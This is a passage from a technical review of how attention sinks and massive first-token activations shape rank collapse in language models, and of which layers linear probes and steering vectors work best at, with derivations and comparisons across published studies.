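Sinks affect which token positions hold concept information. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) scores how evenly heads spread their attention, with high values for nearly uniform attention and low values when each token attends to only one other. Across several models, the average score started between 0.7 and 0.75 and fell to between 0.3 and 0.4 within a few layers. If broad mixing happens mainly in those early layers, a property of a single token, such as naming a city, should still be readable at that token's position many layers later. Tokens can still exchange information when the score is low, however, because a head that always attends to the previous token also scores low.

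If a long prompt mentions one city near the beginning, a probe at the last token can find the city only if earlier mixing or a specific head has brought that information there. Taking the maximum probe score over all tokens may therefore work better. A property such as being in French should be readable at most positions, since nearly every token carries evidence of it. These are predictions, because none of these studies measured probe accuracy at different positions. The layers where mixing is strongest also remain uncertain, because Barbero and colleagues judged the middle layers of Llama 3.1 to be the most active.

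A fixed start symbol has the same vector in every prompt, so it holds no concept information. It can still distort a probe that averages over $n$ tokens, because it adds $w^\top x_1/n$ to the score. This term depends only on the prompt's length, and it can be large when the first token has a massive activation. If French prompts in the training data are longer than English ones, the probe may partly learn to detect length instead of language. Leaving the start symbol out of the average removes this term.

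## Large first-token activations and the drop in rank in middle layers

Attention sinks usually appear with massive activations, which are values in the residual stream thousands of times larger than typical ones. They occur in a few coordinates of a few tokens, most often the first. In many language models, the rank of the matrix of a prompt's token vectors also falls to nearly one after the first few layers and recovers near the end. Skean and colleagues had earlier measured this drop using matrix entropy. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, by Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, traces the drop to the first token's large vector, although the drop resembles the collapse that the theorems predict.

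### How the first token's vector becomes so large

Sun and colleagues find that massive activations start in a few early feedforward blocks. These blocks multiply two functions of their input, so their output can grow with the square of the input's component along certain directions. When a token's vector lines up with such a direction, the block adds a huge vector to that token's residual stream, and the residual connections carry it through the middle layers. Normalisation turns these vectors into nearly identical inputs for attention, whatever the prompt, so heads can easily learn to attend to them.

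According to *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025), the first attention layer separates the first token from later ones, and a sparse set of neurons then gives the first token its large norm. Tokens in a long run of one repeated word also acquire large norms. A simple explanation is that attention averages over tokens. If a prompt contains only the word "the", every such average is the vector for "the", so in a model that uses position only to compute attention weights, every token leaves the first attention layer with the same vector as the first token.

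### Why one long row forces a dominant direction

Let $x_0$ be the first token's vector, and define

$$M = \|x_0\|^2, \qquad R = \sum_{i\ge 1}\|x_i\|^2, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i\ge1}\|x_i\|^2\cos^2\theta_i ,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between $x_i$ and $x_0$. The theorem of Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues states that the largest singular value of the token matrix satisfies

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R .$$

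The proof uses the fact that the square of the largest singular value is the maximum of $\|Xv\|^2$ over all unit vectors $v$. If $v$ points along $x_0$, the first row contributes $M$ to $\|Xv\|^2$ and each other row contributes $\|x_i\|^2\cos^2\theta_i$.

The squared singular values add up to $M+R$, so the top direction holds at least a share

$$p = \frac{M+\alpha R}{M+R}$$

of the total squared norm. This also limits the matrix entropy. For a matrix of rank $r$,

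$$S_1(X) \le p\log\frac{1}{p} + (1-p)\log\frac{r-1}{1-p}.$$

The right-hand side is the entropy when the remaining share $1-p$ is spread evenly over the other $r-1$ directions. The bound requires $p \ge 1/r$, which holds easily when the first token's activation vector is much longer than the others. The bound approaches zero as $p$ approaches one.

Suppose the first token has norm 1,000 and 99 other tokens each have norm 10. Then $M$ is 1,000,000 and $R$ is 9,900, so one direction holds at least 99% of the squared norm, whichever way the other tokens point. The table compares two extreme cases in which the other tokens are at right angles to the first.

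| Other 99 tokens | Share of top direction | Matrix entropy (nats) | Effective rank | Effective rank without first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At right angles to one another | 99.0% | 0.10 | 19.7 | 99 |
| Identical | 99.0% | 0.06 | 1.4 | 1 |

Matrix entropy is close to zero in both cases. Effective rank distinguishes the two cases better because it doesn't square the singular values, but the first token still lowers it from 99 to 19.7 in the top row. So a low rank for the whole matrix isn't evidence that the content tokens (those without massive activations) have merged.

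A later rise in rank isn't evidence that the tokens have separated again, either. If the 99 tokens at right angles grow from norm 10 to norm 300 without changing direction, the exponential of the matrix entropy rises from 1.1 to 86.

The effect also weakens as prompts get longer. A first token with 100 times the norm of each other token holds 99% of the squared norm in a prompt of 100 tokens, 91% in one of 1,000 and 9% in one of 100,000. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the share of variance held by the leading direction in the middle of Pythia 160M, using tokens pooled from many texts. It was 88% when they split the text into chunks of 128 tokens, 67% with chunks of 512 and 33% with chunks of 2,049.

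### Measurements in six models and an ablation

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran 7,500 school maths problems through six models (Pythia 410M and 6.9B, LLaMA3 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 7B and Bloom 1.7B). The first token's norm rose by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, typically within about the first five layers. Matrix entropy dropped at the same point, and the first token became an attention sink for most heads. In Pythia 410M this happened at layer 5 whatever the prompt.

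Across models, layer-to-layer changes in the first token's norm had an average correlation of about −0.9 with changes in entropy. The correlation with changes in the share of sink heads one layer later was weaker, at 0.58. LLaMA3 8B is an outlier because its first token's norm is very large at almost every layer, so it changes little. In Gemma 7B, all tokens start with large norms, and the imbalance develops because the norms of the tokens after the first shrink.

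In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, the entropy bound nearly matched the measured entropy. This is evidence that the first token causes the low entropy, but we can infer little from it about the content tokens. In the worked example, the two extremes differ by less than 0.05 nats.

The researchers then intervened in LLaMA3 8B by removing what the first layer's feedforward block adds to the first token. That token's norm stayed within twice that of the other tokens, instead of growing to a hundred or more times theirs. Entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. Sink heads, normally 85% to 100% of all heads, disappeared. Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up their massive activations in several stages, and the drop in entropy disappeared completely only after the researchers removed all of them. They also mention exceptions in which sinks persisted even though entropy no longer fell.

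The intervention shows that the large vector causes the low entropy. It is less clear how varied the content tokens are, partly because the paper gives these entropies in bits but also labels them as normalised. A value of 0.5 corresponds to only 1.4 equally strong directions if it is in bits, but to ten in a 100-token prompt if it is a fraction of the maximum entropy. Removing the sinks may also make the content tokens mix more than usual. Researchers could avoid both problems by leaving the model unchanged and excluding the first row from the calculation.

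### Measurements without the first token

Delisle and Tan did such a calculation at the middle layer of each model, using tokens pooled from up to 128 Wikipedia passages. The table gives the share of variance along the leading direction, with and without the first position.

| Model | All tokens | Without first position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77% | 67% |
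| Pythia 1.4B | 96% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

In GPT-2 and Llama, the dominant direction comes almost entirely from the first position. In the other models, tokens elsewhere seem to have massive activations too. Leaving out all special tokens lowered the dominant direction's share of the variance to 15% in Gemma 2 2B. In Qwen3 8B, leaving out the 0.8% of tokens with norms more than five times the median lowered the share from 99.7% to 2.9% at layer 7, and from 99.1% to 2.5% at layer 18. The start symbol also matters. When Delisle and Tan ran Llama 3.1 without one, the dominant direction still held 91% of the variance after they dropped the first position.

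These figures make it unlikely that tokens generally collapse onto one direction, but tokens could still merge within each prompt, because the pooled tokens would still vary from prompt to prompt.

Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, measured 14 models on multiple-choice questions and found that in nearly every case the effective rank of a prompt's tokens fell to a minimum inside the network and then rose. In Qwen2.5 7B the minimum was about 11% of the way through, at the fourth of 28 layers. The feedforward block in that layer is one of the two early blocks that Delisle and Tan found to write most strongly along the dominant direction. The match is approximate because Eliasof's main depth comparison for this model sampled only nine depths.

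At the lowest-rank layer, Eliasof also replaced the vectors of one answer option with those of a different option from another prompt. In Pythia 2.8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the copied option became the model's top choice in about 10% of cases. That option's score rose far more than when the vectors came from an unrelated option. The token vectors at this layer therefore still held detailed information about individual answers.

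He does not report the rank without the first token, but he repeated the measurement after subtracting the mean token and scaling every token to the same length. The rank still reached its minimum inside the network in 91% of cases. This check doesn't remove the first token's influence, because a very long vector also shifts the mean. In the example with 100 tokens, subtracting the mean removes one hundredth of the first token's vector from every other token. That hundredth has norm 10, the same as each content token. Content tokens that were at right angles then have cosines of about 0.5 with one another, or about 0.99 if the first token has norm 10,000.

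### Mixing, compression and refinement

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues use the rise and fall of massive activations to divide a model's layers into three phases:

| Phase | Relative depth | Attention | First token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing | 0–20% | Broad | Not yet dominant |
| Compression | 20–85% | Mostly on sinks | Over 1,000 times as long as the others |
| Refinement | 85–100% | Sharp, often on the token itself or the previous one | Less than 10 times as long |

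The boundaries between phases are approximate. In some models the mixing phase lasts only one layer, and content tokens begin to grow 40% to 60% of the way through, long before the last phase. Bloom, the only one of the six models without rotary position encoding, returns to broad mixing at the end. Across 20,000 web texts, sink strength in the middle layers varied from prompt to prompt, while the amount of early mixing hardly changed.

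Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues then compared the phases with performance on different tasks. They trained a linear probe at every layer on four multiple-choice datasets and one sentiment dataset, and accuracy peaked between 25% and 75% of the model's depth. Performance peaked in the same range on 32 tasks that use a text's vector, such as search and clustering, where middle layers did 10% to 20% better than early or late ones.

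Next-token prediction, by contrast, improved up to the last layer. The researchers measured this by applying the model's final output matrix to earlier layers, a method called the logit lens. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, fell from over 10,000 in early layers to between 10 and 25 at the end. In large enough models, accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed flat through the first 40% to 60% of the layers and then rose sharply.

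The logit lens can miss information that early layers store in a different form. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained a separate linear correction for each layer. With these corrections, the model's final prediction ranked first at a fifth to a third of positions after one layer, compared with about 1% for the logit lens in early layers. Accuracy still improved up to the last layer. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also tried trained corrections on three models and saw the same pattern on multiple-choice questions, so their result doesn't depend only on the logit lens.

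### Whether compression helps probes

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that probes do well in the middle layers because compression concentrates features in a few directions, which makes them easier to read. But the dominant direction in their theorem is the first token's. A probe on the last token doesn't use the first token's row. If a probe averages over tokens and the first token is a fixed start symbol, that token's row adds information only about the prompt's length.

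Delisle and Tan tested the dominant direction by training probes on four text classification tasks, using the average of up to 64 token vectors at each model's middle layer. Probes given only the dominant direction averaged 38% to 40% accuracy, compared with about 35% for guessing among equally common classes. Probes given the full vectors reached 79% to 86%. Removing the dominant direction from those vectors changed accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points in all eight models.

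The models' predictions don't always depend on how token values along this direction vary with the prompt. When Delisle and Tan replaced each token's value with the average for its position, prediction loss stayed at 2.600 nats in Llama 3.1 8B and rose by only 0.004 nats in GPT-2. In Qwen2.5 7B, it rose from 2.58 to 4.44 nats, perhaps because the positions of the tokens with large activations vary from prompt to prompt.

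The overlap in depth is also weak evidence, because the compression phase covers about two thirds of the network and many kinds of peak would fall inside it by chance. In LLaMA3 8B, the first token's vector is very long at almost every layer, so its length can't explain why accuracy is higher in the middle than near either end. The probes' training may also have affected the comparison, because Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trained them for one pass through the data with the same learning rate at every layer, although vector lengths differ greatly between layers.

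The order is different in the DNA model Evo. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) finds that Evo compresses its representations at layer 11, and recommends extracting vectors from layer 10, just before the compression. The recommendation is based partly on numerical stability, not on accuracy alone.

Massive activations could still help probes indirectly, because they produce sinks, which limit mixing and may keep content tokens distinct. Researchers could test this by removing the massive activations and training probes on what remains, but Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report no probe results for their altered models.

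Such a test would be hard to interpret in some models. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction from the output of one early feedforward block in Llama 3.1 8B, the loss rose from 2.6 to 10.9 nats. Guessing uniformly over the vocabulary would give about 11.8. Removing a random direction had no effect, and restoring the original component at the middle layer lowered the loss only to 10.8. A drop in probe accuracy could therefore simply mean that the model no longer worked. Pythia 6.9B might be a better choice, since a similar removal raised its loss only from 2.97 to 3.21.

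### Studies in which rank rises

Lombardo and colleagues also found three phases in eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They identified the phases from the trained corrections described above. At each layer, they found the directions that the correction uses most and measured how similar these were to the next layer's directions. This similarity rose over roughly the first 20% of the layers, stayed high until about 79% of the way through the model, and then fell.

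The phase boundaries are close to those of Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, but the rank profile is different. The effective rank of the token vectors rose during the first phase and then stayed roughly constant to the last layer. Only the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model dipped in the middle layers, by about 80 dimensions. In seven of the eight models, the rank of the updates that layers add to the residual stream fell in the last phase, while their length grew up to tenfold. The paper's summary describes a rank that "expands, stabilizes, and concentrates", and the final concentration occurs in these updates, not in the stream itself.

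Lombardo and colleagues also found that extra layers mostly lengthen the middle phase. In the Qwen family, the last phase had the same number of layers whatever the model's depth. Defining the phases by fixed percentages of depth may therefore misplace their boundaries in very deep or very shallow models.

The conflicting results on rank may come from how the researchers treated the first token, but they do not say whether they included it. Delisle and Tan found that one direction accounted for 99.9% of the variance in Qwen2.5 7B. Including tokens with such large activations would normally lower the effective rank sharply, unless the passages were long enough to dilute their influence.

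Other studies measure intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe a set of points locally. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that the intrinsic dimension of a single prompt's tokens peaks in early to middle layers. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) measures it across the last tokens of 50,000 Wikipedia passages and finds a peak in the middle layers of every model tested.

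| Study | Vectors compared | Measure | Change with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | Tokens of one prompt, including the first | Matrix entropy | Drops early, recovers late |
| Eliasof | Tokens of one prompt, minus their mean | Exponential of matrix entropy | Drops to a minimum, then rises |
| Lombardo and colleagues | Tokens from many texts | Effective rank | Rises early, then stays level |
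| *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* | Tokens of one prompt | Intrinsic dimension | Peaks in early to middle layers |
| *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* | Last tokens of many texts | Intrinsic dimension | Peaks in middle layers |

These profiles can all be correct. The second intrinsic-dimension study estimates dimension from each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours, so a single distant point has little effect. The same point can dominate matrix entropy, which weights every vector by its squared length. Intrinsic dimension and rank also differ for curved sets. For example, points along a curve that winds through 50 dimensions have an intrinsic dimension of one but a rank of 50.

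The comparison across texts is the most relevant of the five to a last-token probe because it uses the same kind of vectors. It peaks where the whole-prompt measurements dip. This high intrinsic dimension is hard to reconcile with the idea that these vectors are easy to read because they occupy fewer dimensions, though it doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can find a given concept.

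## Which layers probes read best, and whether collapse predicts them

The accounts of depth in the preceding sections predict different best layers for a linear probe. If tokens simply grow more alike at every layer, probe accuracy should peak early and then fall steadily. If averaging first removes noise and later mixes tokens that differ, as in the two-class graph, accuracy should peak in the middle layers. If compression makes features easier to read, as *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* proposes, accuracy should peak where the entropy of a prompt's tokens is lowest.

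A fourth explanation, which doesn't involve collapse, is that a language model's last layers may convert a general description of the text into scores for particular words, because training rewards the model only for predicting the next token. If so, probes should do best shortly before this conversion, and a model trained for another purpose should have a different best layer.

Steady collapse and mixing predict a drop in probe accuracy in late layers only for properties of single tokens, because averaging preserves what the tokens have in common. Most layer-by-layer studies probe properties of whole prompts, such as sentiment or truth, so a late drop in their results is not evidence for either account.

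### Intermediate layers against the last layer

Skean and colleagues took text vectors from every layer of several models and scored them on 32 classification, clustering and reranking tasks. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer, often one near the middle, beat the last layer. Average absolute gains ranged from 2% to 16%. Choosing the best of many layers after seeing the scores inflates such gains a little. The gains also don't show that the middle layers differ much from one another.

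The advantage appeared in three kinds of model with different entropy profiles. Pythia, a decoder, has a pronounced dip in prompt entropy in its middle layers. BERT, which processes text in both directions, has high entropy throughout, so the advantage doesn't require a dip. Mamba replaces attention with a recurrence, so softmax attention can't be the only cause. Token mixing could still be a cause, because a recurrence also mixes tokens. It is unclear how closely Mamba's entropy profile resembles Pythia's, because one caption in the paper describes pronounced mid-depth changes in both models, while the main text calls Mamba's curves flatter and more uniform.

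Skean and colleagues also compared seven measures with task scores across the layers of Pythia 410M and found strong associations for all of them. The strongest were for two measures of how little a text's vector changes after small edits to its characters, and one of how sharply the path from token to token turns. The association for entropy was weaker than these three. The main statistic, distance correlation, has no sign, so it can't show whether low or high entropy goes with good scores.

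Fine-tuned models are further evidence that entropy is a poor guide. The same team compared Llama 3 8B with two versions that other researchers had trained to produce better text vectors. Small edits to a text changed both versions' vectors less than the original model's, but one version had higher prompt entropy than the original model and the other had lower.

Measurements inside each layer appear to link the compression to residual connections. The outputs of attention and feedforward blocks were only mildly compressed, but entropy dropped sharply once the residual connection added the existing stream. Skean and colleagues suggest that residual connections filter out noise. A simpler explanation is that most blocks don't write the first token's massive activation again, so it appears in the sum but not in their outputs.

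### How flat the curve is

For many concepts, the choice among middle and late layers makes little difference. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested ten depths in LLaMA 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They computed linear probes directly from the class means and covariances of the last token's vector. The three concepts were whether an answer is true, whether a review is positive, and whether the model answers a trivia question correctly in at least one of six attempts.

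Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The table shows their results averaged over the three models.

| Depth | Truth | Sentiment | Correct answer within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.860 | 0.875 | 0.732 |
| 1/4 | 0.914 | 0.933 | 0.897 |
| 3/8 | 0.948 | 0.971 | 0.927 |
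| 7/16 | 0.963 | 0.974 | 0.931 |
| 1/2 | 0.965 | 0.974 | 0.934 |
| 3/4 | 0.949 | 0.963 | 0.928 |
| 7/8 | 0.944 | 0.962 | 0.926 |

From three eighths of the depth upward, AUROC varied by less than 0.03 for every model and concept, so there is little difference between these layers for any theory to explain. Sadeghi and Becker chose their main layer in advance, at about 44% of depth, and its AUROC was within 0.006 of the best layer's in all nine cases.

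However, AUROC can't exceed 1, so differences between scores near 1 look small. On truth, the average of one minus the AUROC rises from 0.035 halfway through the models to 0.056 seven eighths of the way through, an increase of about 60%. The sweep also stops before the last layer.

Probe accuracy peaks more clearly on harder data. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built pairs of factual statements that differ only in the answer, such as whether a man served in the US Army or the Marine Corps. The false answer is true of someone else, so a probe can't rely on odd-looking words. They trained last-token probes with 100,000 labels at every layer of seven Qwen2.5 models. The probes did little better than chance at the first layer. In all seven models, the best layer was between 64% and 80% of the way through, and error rose after it.

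Probe error was higher at the last layer than at the best layer, by 0.084 in the smallest model (24 layers) and by 0.018 in the largest (80 layers). Each gap is about 30% of the error that last-token probes reach in that model with a million labels. If every layer destroyed some information, the deeper model should lose a larger share, though it is also much wider.

Results for other properties are similar. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) finds that probes for whether a maths problem has a solution are usually most accurate in middle to late layers, such as layer 16 of an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Accuracy then levels off or declines slightly.

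It isn't clear whether share of depth or distance from the end better describes where the best layer is. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) supports distance from the end. In Qwen3 models with 28, 36 and 64 layers, the median best layer for detecting false answers was 9, 11 and 11 layers from the end at one token position, and 9, 11 and 7 at another. This fits Lombardo and colleagues' finding that the last phase of processing has the same number of layers in Qwen models of any depth. But in Wu and Wei's results, the best layer was 8 to 10 layers from the end in the four smaller models and 16 to 19 in the three larger ones.

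### Probe type, token position and pooling

The studies also differ in how they turn a prompt into a single vector. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) averages over all tokens except special ones such as the start symbol. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) uses the last token of 20-token passages.

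| Study | Property | Vector | Probe | Best depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Becker | Truth, sentiment | Last token | Linear, from means and covariances | 44–56% |
| Wu and Wei | Truth | Last token | Logistic regression | 64–80% |
| Odonnat and colleagues | 24 text classification tasks | Mean over tokens | Logistic regression | 50–70% |
| Cheng and colleagues | Sentence structure and plausibility | Last token | Small neural network | Level after a rise in early to middle layers |

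Pooling and probe type don't account for these differences. Sadeghi and Becker trained linear probes for truth on last-token vectors, as did Wu and Wei, yet the two studies' best layers hardly overlap in depth. The studies used different datasets, and one used instruction-tuned models while the other used base models. The first study had about 3,000 labels, and the second had 100,000.

Wu and Wei tested some of these choices. Replacing the linear probe with a neural network of 256 hidden units lowered AUROC by only 0.001 on average across 13 models. Token position mattered more. With 100 labels, the last token gave the lowest error. With 10,000 labels, a probe that learned a weight for each of the last 64 positions reduced error by 0.025 to 0.046 compared with the last-token probe.

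Sadeghi and Becker found that averaging over tokens slightly lowered AUROC for truth and slightly raised it for sentiment, though none of the increases was statistically significant. Taking the maximum score over tokens lowered AUROC by 0.04 to 0.10. This doesn't test whether the maximum helps with a property of one token, such as naming a city, because the probe's direction came from last tokens only and sentiment usually spreads across a review. Neither study repeated its pooling comparison at every layer, so pooling could still change which layer probes read best.

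### The place within a layer

For averaged vectors, where a probe reads within a layer can matter more than which layer it reads. Odonnat and colleagues tested nine Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models on classification tasks in 31 languages. Compared with probing the residual stream after the last layer, probing it at 60% of depth raised accuracy by only 0.5 percentage points on average, and lowered it in one model. Probing the normalised copy that enters the feedforward block at the same depth raised accuracy by 2.4 points. The residual stream after a layer was not the best place to probe in any of the nine models.

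The normalised copy contains no information that the stream lacks at that point, so normalisation must make the information easier for the probe to use. It may do this by giving all token vectors similar lengths before the probe averages them, so that a few tokens with massive activations can't dominate the mean. The gain was largest, at 3.5 points, in Qwen3 8B, where Delisle and Tan found such tokens. But in their tests of other models, removing the dominant direction hardly changed probe accuracy. The learned scale in normalisation could also help by shrinking unhelpful coordinates.

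Part of the apparent difference between layers may therefore come from changes in scale. A comparison of raw stream vectors alone can't separate this effect from a loss of information.

### Building features and predicting tokens

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, proposed an early version of the training-objective account. They deleted single layers, or swapped neighbouring ones, in GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models. Changing the first layer was disastrous, but changes to middle layers did little damage. From these and other tests they inferred four overlapping stages:

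1. Early layers join pieces of words and names.
2. The next layers build features of the text.
3. From about halfway, the model turns these features into predictions of the next token.
4. The last layers remove features that would add noise to the prediction.

During the second stage, the logit lens shows little progress towards the final prediction, but earlier studies that Lad and colleagues cite found that probes improve quickly in these layers. The fourth stage would explain why probes get worse near the end, although Lad and colleagues did not test this with probes.

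Cheng and colleagues compared probe accuracy with the intrinsic dimension of last-token vectors across many passages in five 32-layer models. Probes for sentence structure and plausibility came close to their maximum accuracy where this dimension peaked, then stayed roughly level. Linear probes for sentiment and toxicity did the same. In four models, the peak lasted from about layer 7 to layer 20. In the fifth, OPT, it came at layers 17 to 23, and accuracy levelled off later too.

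So these properties become readable when the vectors of different passages vary in many ways, which is further evidence against the idea that compression across prompts makes features readable.

*Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (2024) links the same peak to the start of next-token prediction. It uses each layer's vectors to predict activity in brain areas that process language. In one model, these predictions were most accurate at layer 17, the same layer where next-token loss began to fall sharply. Across layers, accuracy correlated with intrinsic dimension at 0.85.

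### Properties of single tokens

Collapse theory makes its clearest prediction for properties of single tokens, the simplest of which is the token's identity. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that linear probes identify tokens best in the earliest layers. Their error rises with depth, as collapse would predict, but it peaks in roughly the middle half of the network and then falls.

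The recovery suggests that the middle layers still contain the token's identity, but in a form that linear probes can't read. Under a causal mask, information about a token can reach only its own position and later ones, and later positions can't send it back. If the probe can identify the token again in a late layer, that token's own vector must have kept the information, unless the probe can infer the token from context alone. The residual connection could have carried the information through the middle layers.

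Cheng and colleagues found a similar curve for probes that test whether a particular word occurs in a passage. Accuracy fell sharply after the first few layers and tended to rise again after the peak in intrinsic dimension. They suggest the model needs concrete words again as it prepares its output. Attention could also retrieve information about the word from its original position, so the last token's vector need not have stored it in every layer.

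### Models with other training objectives

If specialisation for next-token prediction causes the late fall, models with another objective should lack it. Skean and colleagues tested this with image models. In four models that don't generate an image piece by piece, accuracy rose to the last layer. In AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image, accuracy peaked in the middle layers, where entropy also dipped.

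The contrast was weaker in the 15 image models that Odonnat and colleagues tested. The best module to probe was most often in the last layer, but on some datasets earlier layers did better, even in models without a next-patch objective. Among versions with 307 million parameters, choosing the best layer and module raised accuracy by 4.4 points in the supervised model and by only 1.8 in AIMv2, which predicts patches in order. These gains partly reflect the choice of module, so they don't measure the effect of depth alone.

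Diffusion language models are a closer comparison, because they process text but learn to restore corrupted passages. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) trained sentiment and topic probes on four of them. Sentiment accuracy mostly rose with depth and levelled off in the upper layers, although in one small model it first dropped from 81.5% to 77.8%. Topic accuracy peaked at the last layer of a 12-layer model, layer 23 of the 28-layer Dream, and layer 28 of the 32-layer LLaDA.

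The training-objective account predicts these late peaks, but the contrast with next-token models is modest because sentiment accuracy barely falls in those models either. Dream also began as the next-token model Qwen2.5, and Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, found that the similarity between its neighbouring layers still follows Qwen2.5's closely. LLaDA, trained from scratch, has a different profile. Its first 13 layers hardly change the direction of the token vectors, and most of the change comes later.

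Even this difference may partly reflect massive activations. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) finds one coordinate in LLaDA that stays extremely large at all tokens through the first half of the network. Such a coordinate can keep cosine similarity high even when the other coordinates change. LLaDA also lacks a causal mask, so we can't attribute its difference from Qwen2.5 to the objective alone. The same problem affects Skean and colleagues' comparison of BERT with Pythia.

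### Unfamiliar data

Intermediate layers may also do better because the probed data differ from the model's training data. Late layers might learn features that are more specific to the training data and transfer less well than those of earlier layers. Odonnat and colleagues found support for this in image models. The harder a dataset was for the baseline probe, the more the best layer and module improved on that baseline (rank correlation 0.87). Part of this correlation is automatic, because a probe that is already 99% accurate has almost no room to improve.

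Two controlled tests partly avoid that problem. Odonnat and colleagues trained probes on clean photographs and tested them on blurred or noisy versions. The best layer moved earlier as the damage became more severe. They also fine-tuned an image model on the probed data. Before fine-tuning, accuracy peaked at intermediate layers when the data were very unlike the model's original training data. Afterwards, it rose steadily to the last layer.

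The second test shows that passing information through many attention layers does not inevitably produce a peak in the middle. But it doesn't separate distribution shift from the training objective, because fine-tuning changed both the images and the task. Odonnat and colleagues did not run these controlled tests on language models.

### How the predictions fare

Steady collapse with depth predicts the probe results worst. In the language models above, probes for truth improve over many layers, and even the decline in token identity reverses. Features take several layers to compute, so steady collapse could allow for some early improvement, but a peak 80% of the way through an 80-layer model would still be hard to explain.

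The account based on noise removal and mixing correctly predicts that some depth helps and that more can hurt. But it doesn't predict that probes for truth, a property of the whole statement, become less accurate in late layers. In the graph model, the best number of layers also depends on the size of the graph, not the network's depth, so the best layer number should be about the same in shallow and deep models. Wu and Wei instead found the best layer at 16 in a 24-layer model and 64 in an 80-layer model. The counts of sink heads suggest that deeper models may mix less per layer, which would reduce the conflict.

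In some models, probes do well at layers where representations are compressed, but the lowest-entropy layer is not generally the best one to probe. In Qwen2.5 7B, Eliasof found that the rank of a prompt's token representations was lowest at layer 4 of 28, while Wu and Wei found that layer 19 was best for probing truth.

*Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* uses layer 10 of the DNA model Evo, just before compression. This choice is weak evidence on whether collapse predicts which layers probes read best, because the chapter that makes it doesn't compare classification accuracy across layers. The compression also occurred with random and repetitive DNA, so it didn't depend on biological content.

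The training-objective account fits the language results best. It explains why accuracy peaks before the end, and why it then falls only slightly for properties that are still useful for prediction. It could also explain why probes for whether a correct answer is within reach stay accurate seven eighths of the way through the model, since that property concerns the coming output. Its main weakness is that it doesn't predict exactly where the peak should be. Distribution shift could produce a similar curve, and the existing language studies don't separate the two explanations.

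### An experiment to separate the accounts

A suitable experiment would train several copies of one small decoder on next-token prediction. Half the copies would use gated attention, which can remove massive activations. Researchers would then switch half the gated copies and half the ungated ones to labelling the topic of the text so far, keeping the causal mask, depth and training texts the same.

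They would then probe every layer for two properties that neither objective targets, one of whole prompts and one of single tokens. Each probe would need familiar and unfamiliar texts, the same number of labels, and both raw and normalised vectors. Rank measurements should leave out tokens with massive activations.

If compression helps probes, removing the massive activations should flatten or move the peak in probe accuracy. If specialisation for output matters, changing the training objective should move the peak even when the rank profile stays the same. Distribution shift would make the best layer differ between familiar and unfamiliar texts within the same model. Mixing would mainly reduce accuracy in late layers for the single-token property, and only in models where the differences between tokens shrink.

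## Which layers steer best, and whether collapse predicts them

A probe only has to find a concept in one layer's vectors, but a steering vector has to last through later layers and change what they compute. Attention averages token vectors, so later layers could average the steering vector away. Whether they do depends mainly on how many tokens receive it.

### What averaging does to a steering vector

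Suppose a researcher adds the vector $v$ to every token, which turns $X$ into $X + \mathbf{1}v^\top$, while the attention weights $A$ stay fixed. Each row of $A$ sums to one, so the output of a head is

$$A\,(X + \mathbf{1}v^\top)\,W = AXW + \mathbf{1}v^\top W .$$

Every token gains the same vector, $W^\top v$, regardless of the attention pattern or prompt length. The steering vector therefore adds to the tokens' common part, which averaging does not change. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) derive the same result in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* for a vector added to the values of one head.

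If a vector $v$ is added only to token $k$, token $i$ gains $a_{ik}W^\top v$, so the effect depends on how strongly token $i$ attends to token $k$. If attention is uniform over 128 tokens, each token gains only $1/128$ of $W^\top v$.

The table shows both kinds of steering over ten layers of such a network, with $W$ equal to 0.5 times the identity. The numbers are multiples of the original vector.

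| Vector added to | Measured at | No residual connection | Residual connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token | Every token | 0.001 | 58 |
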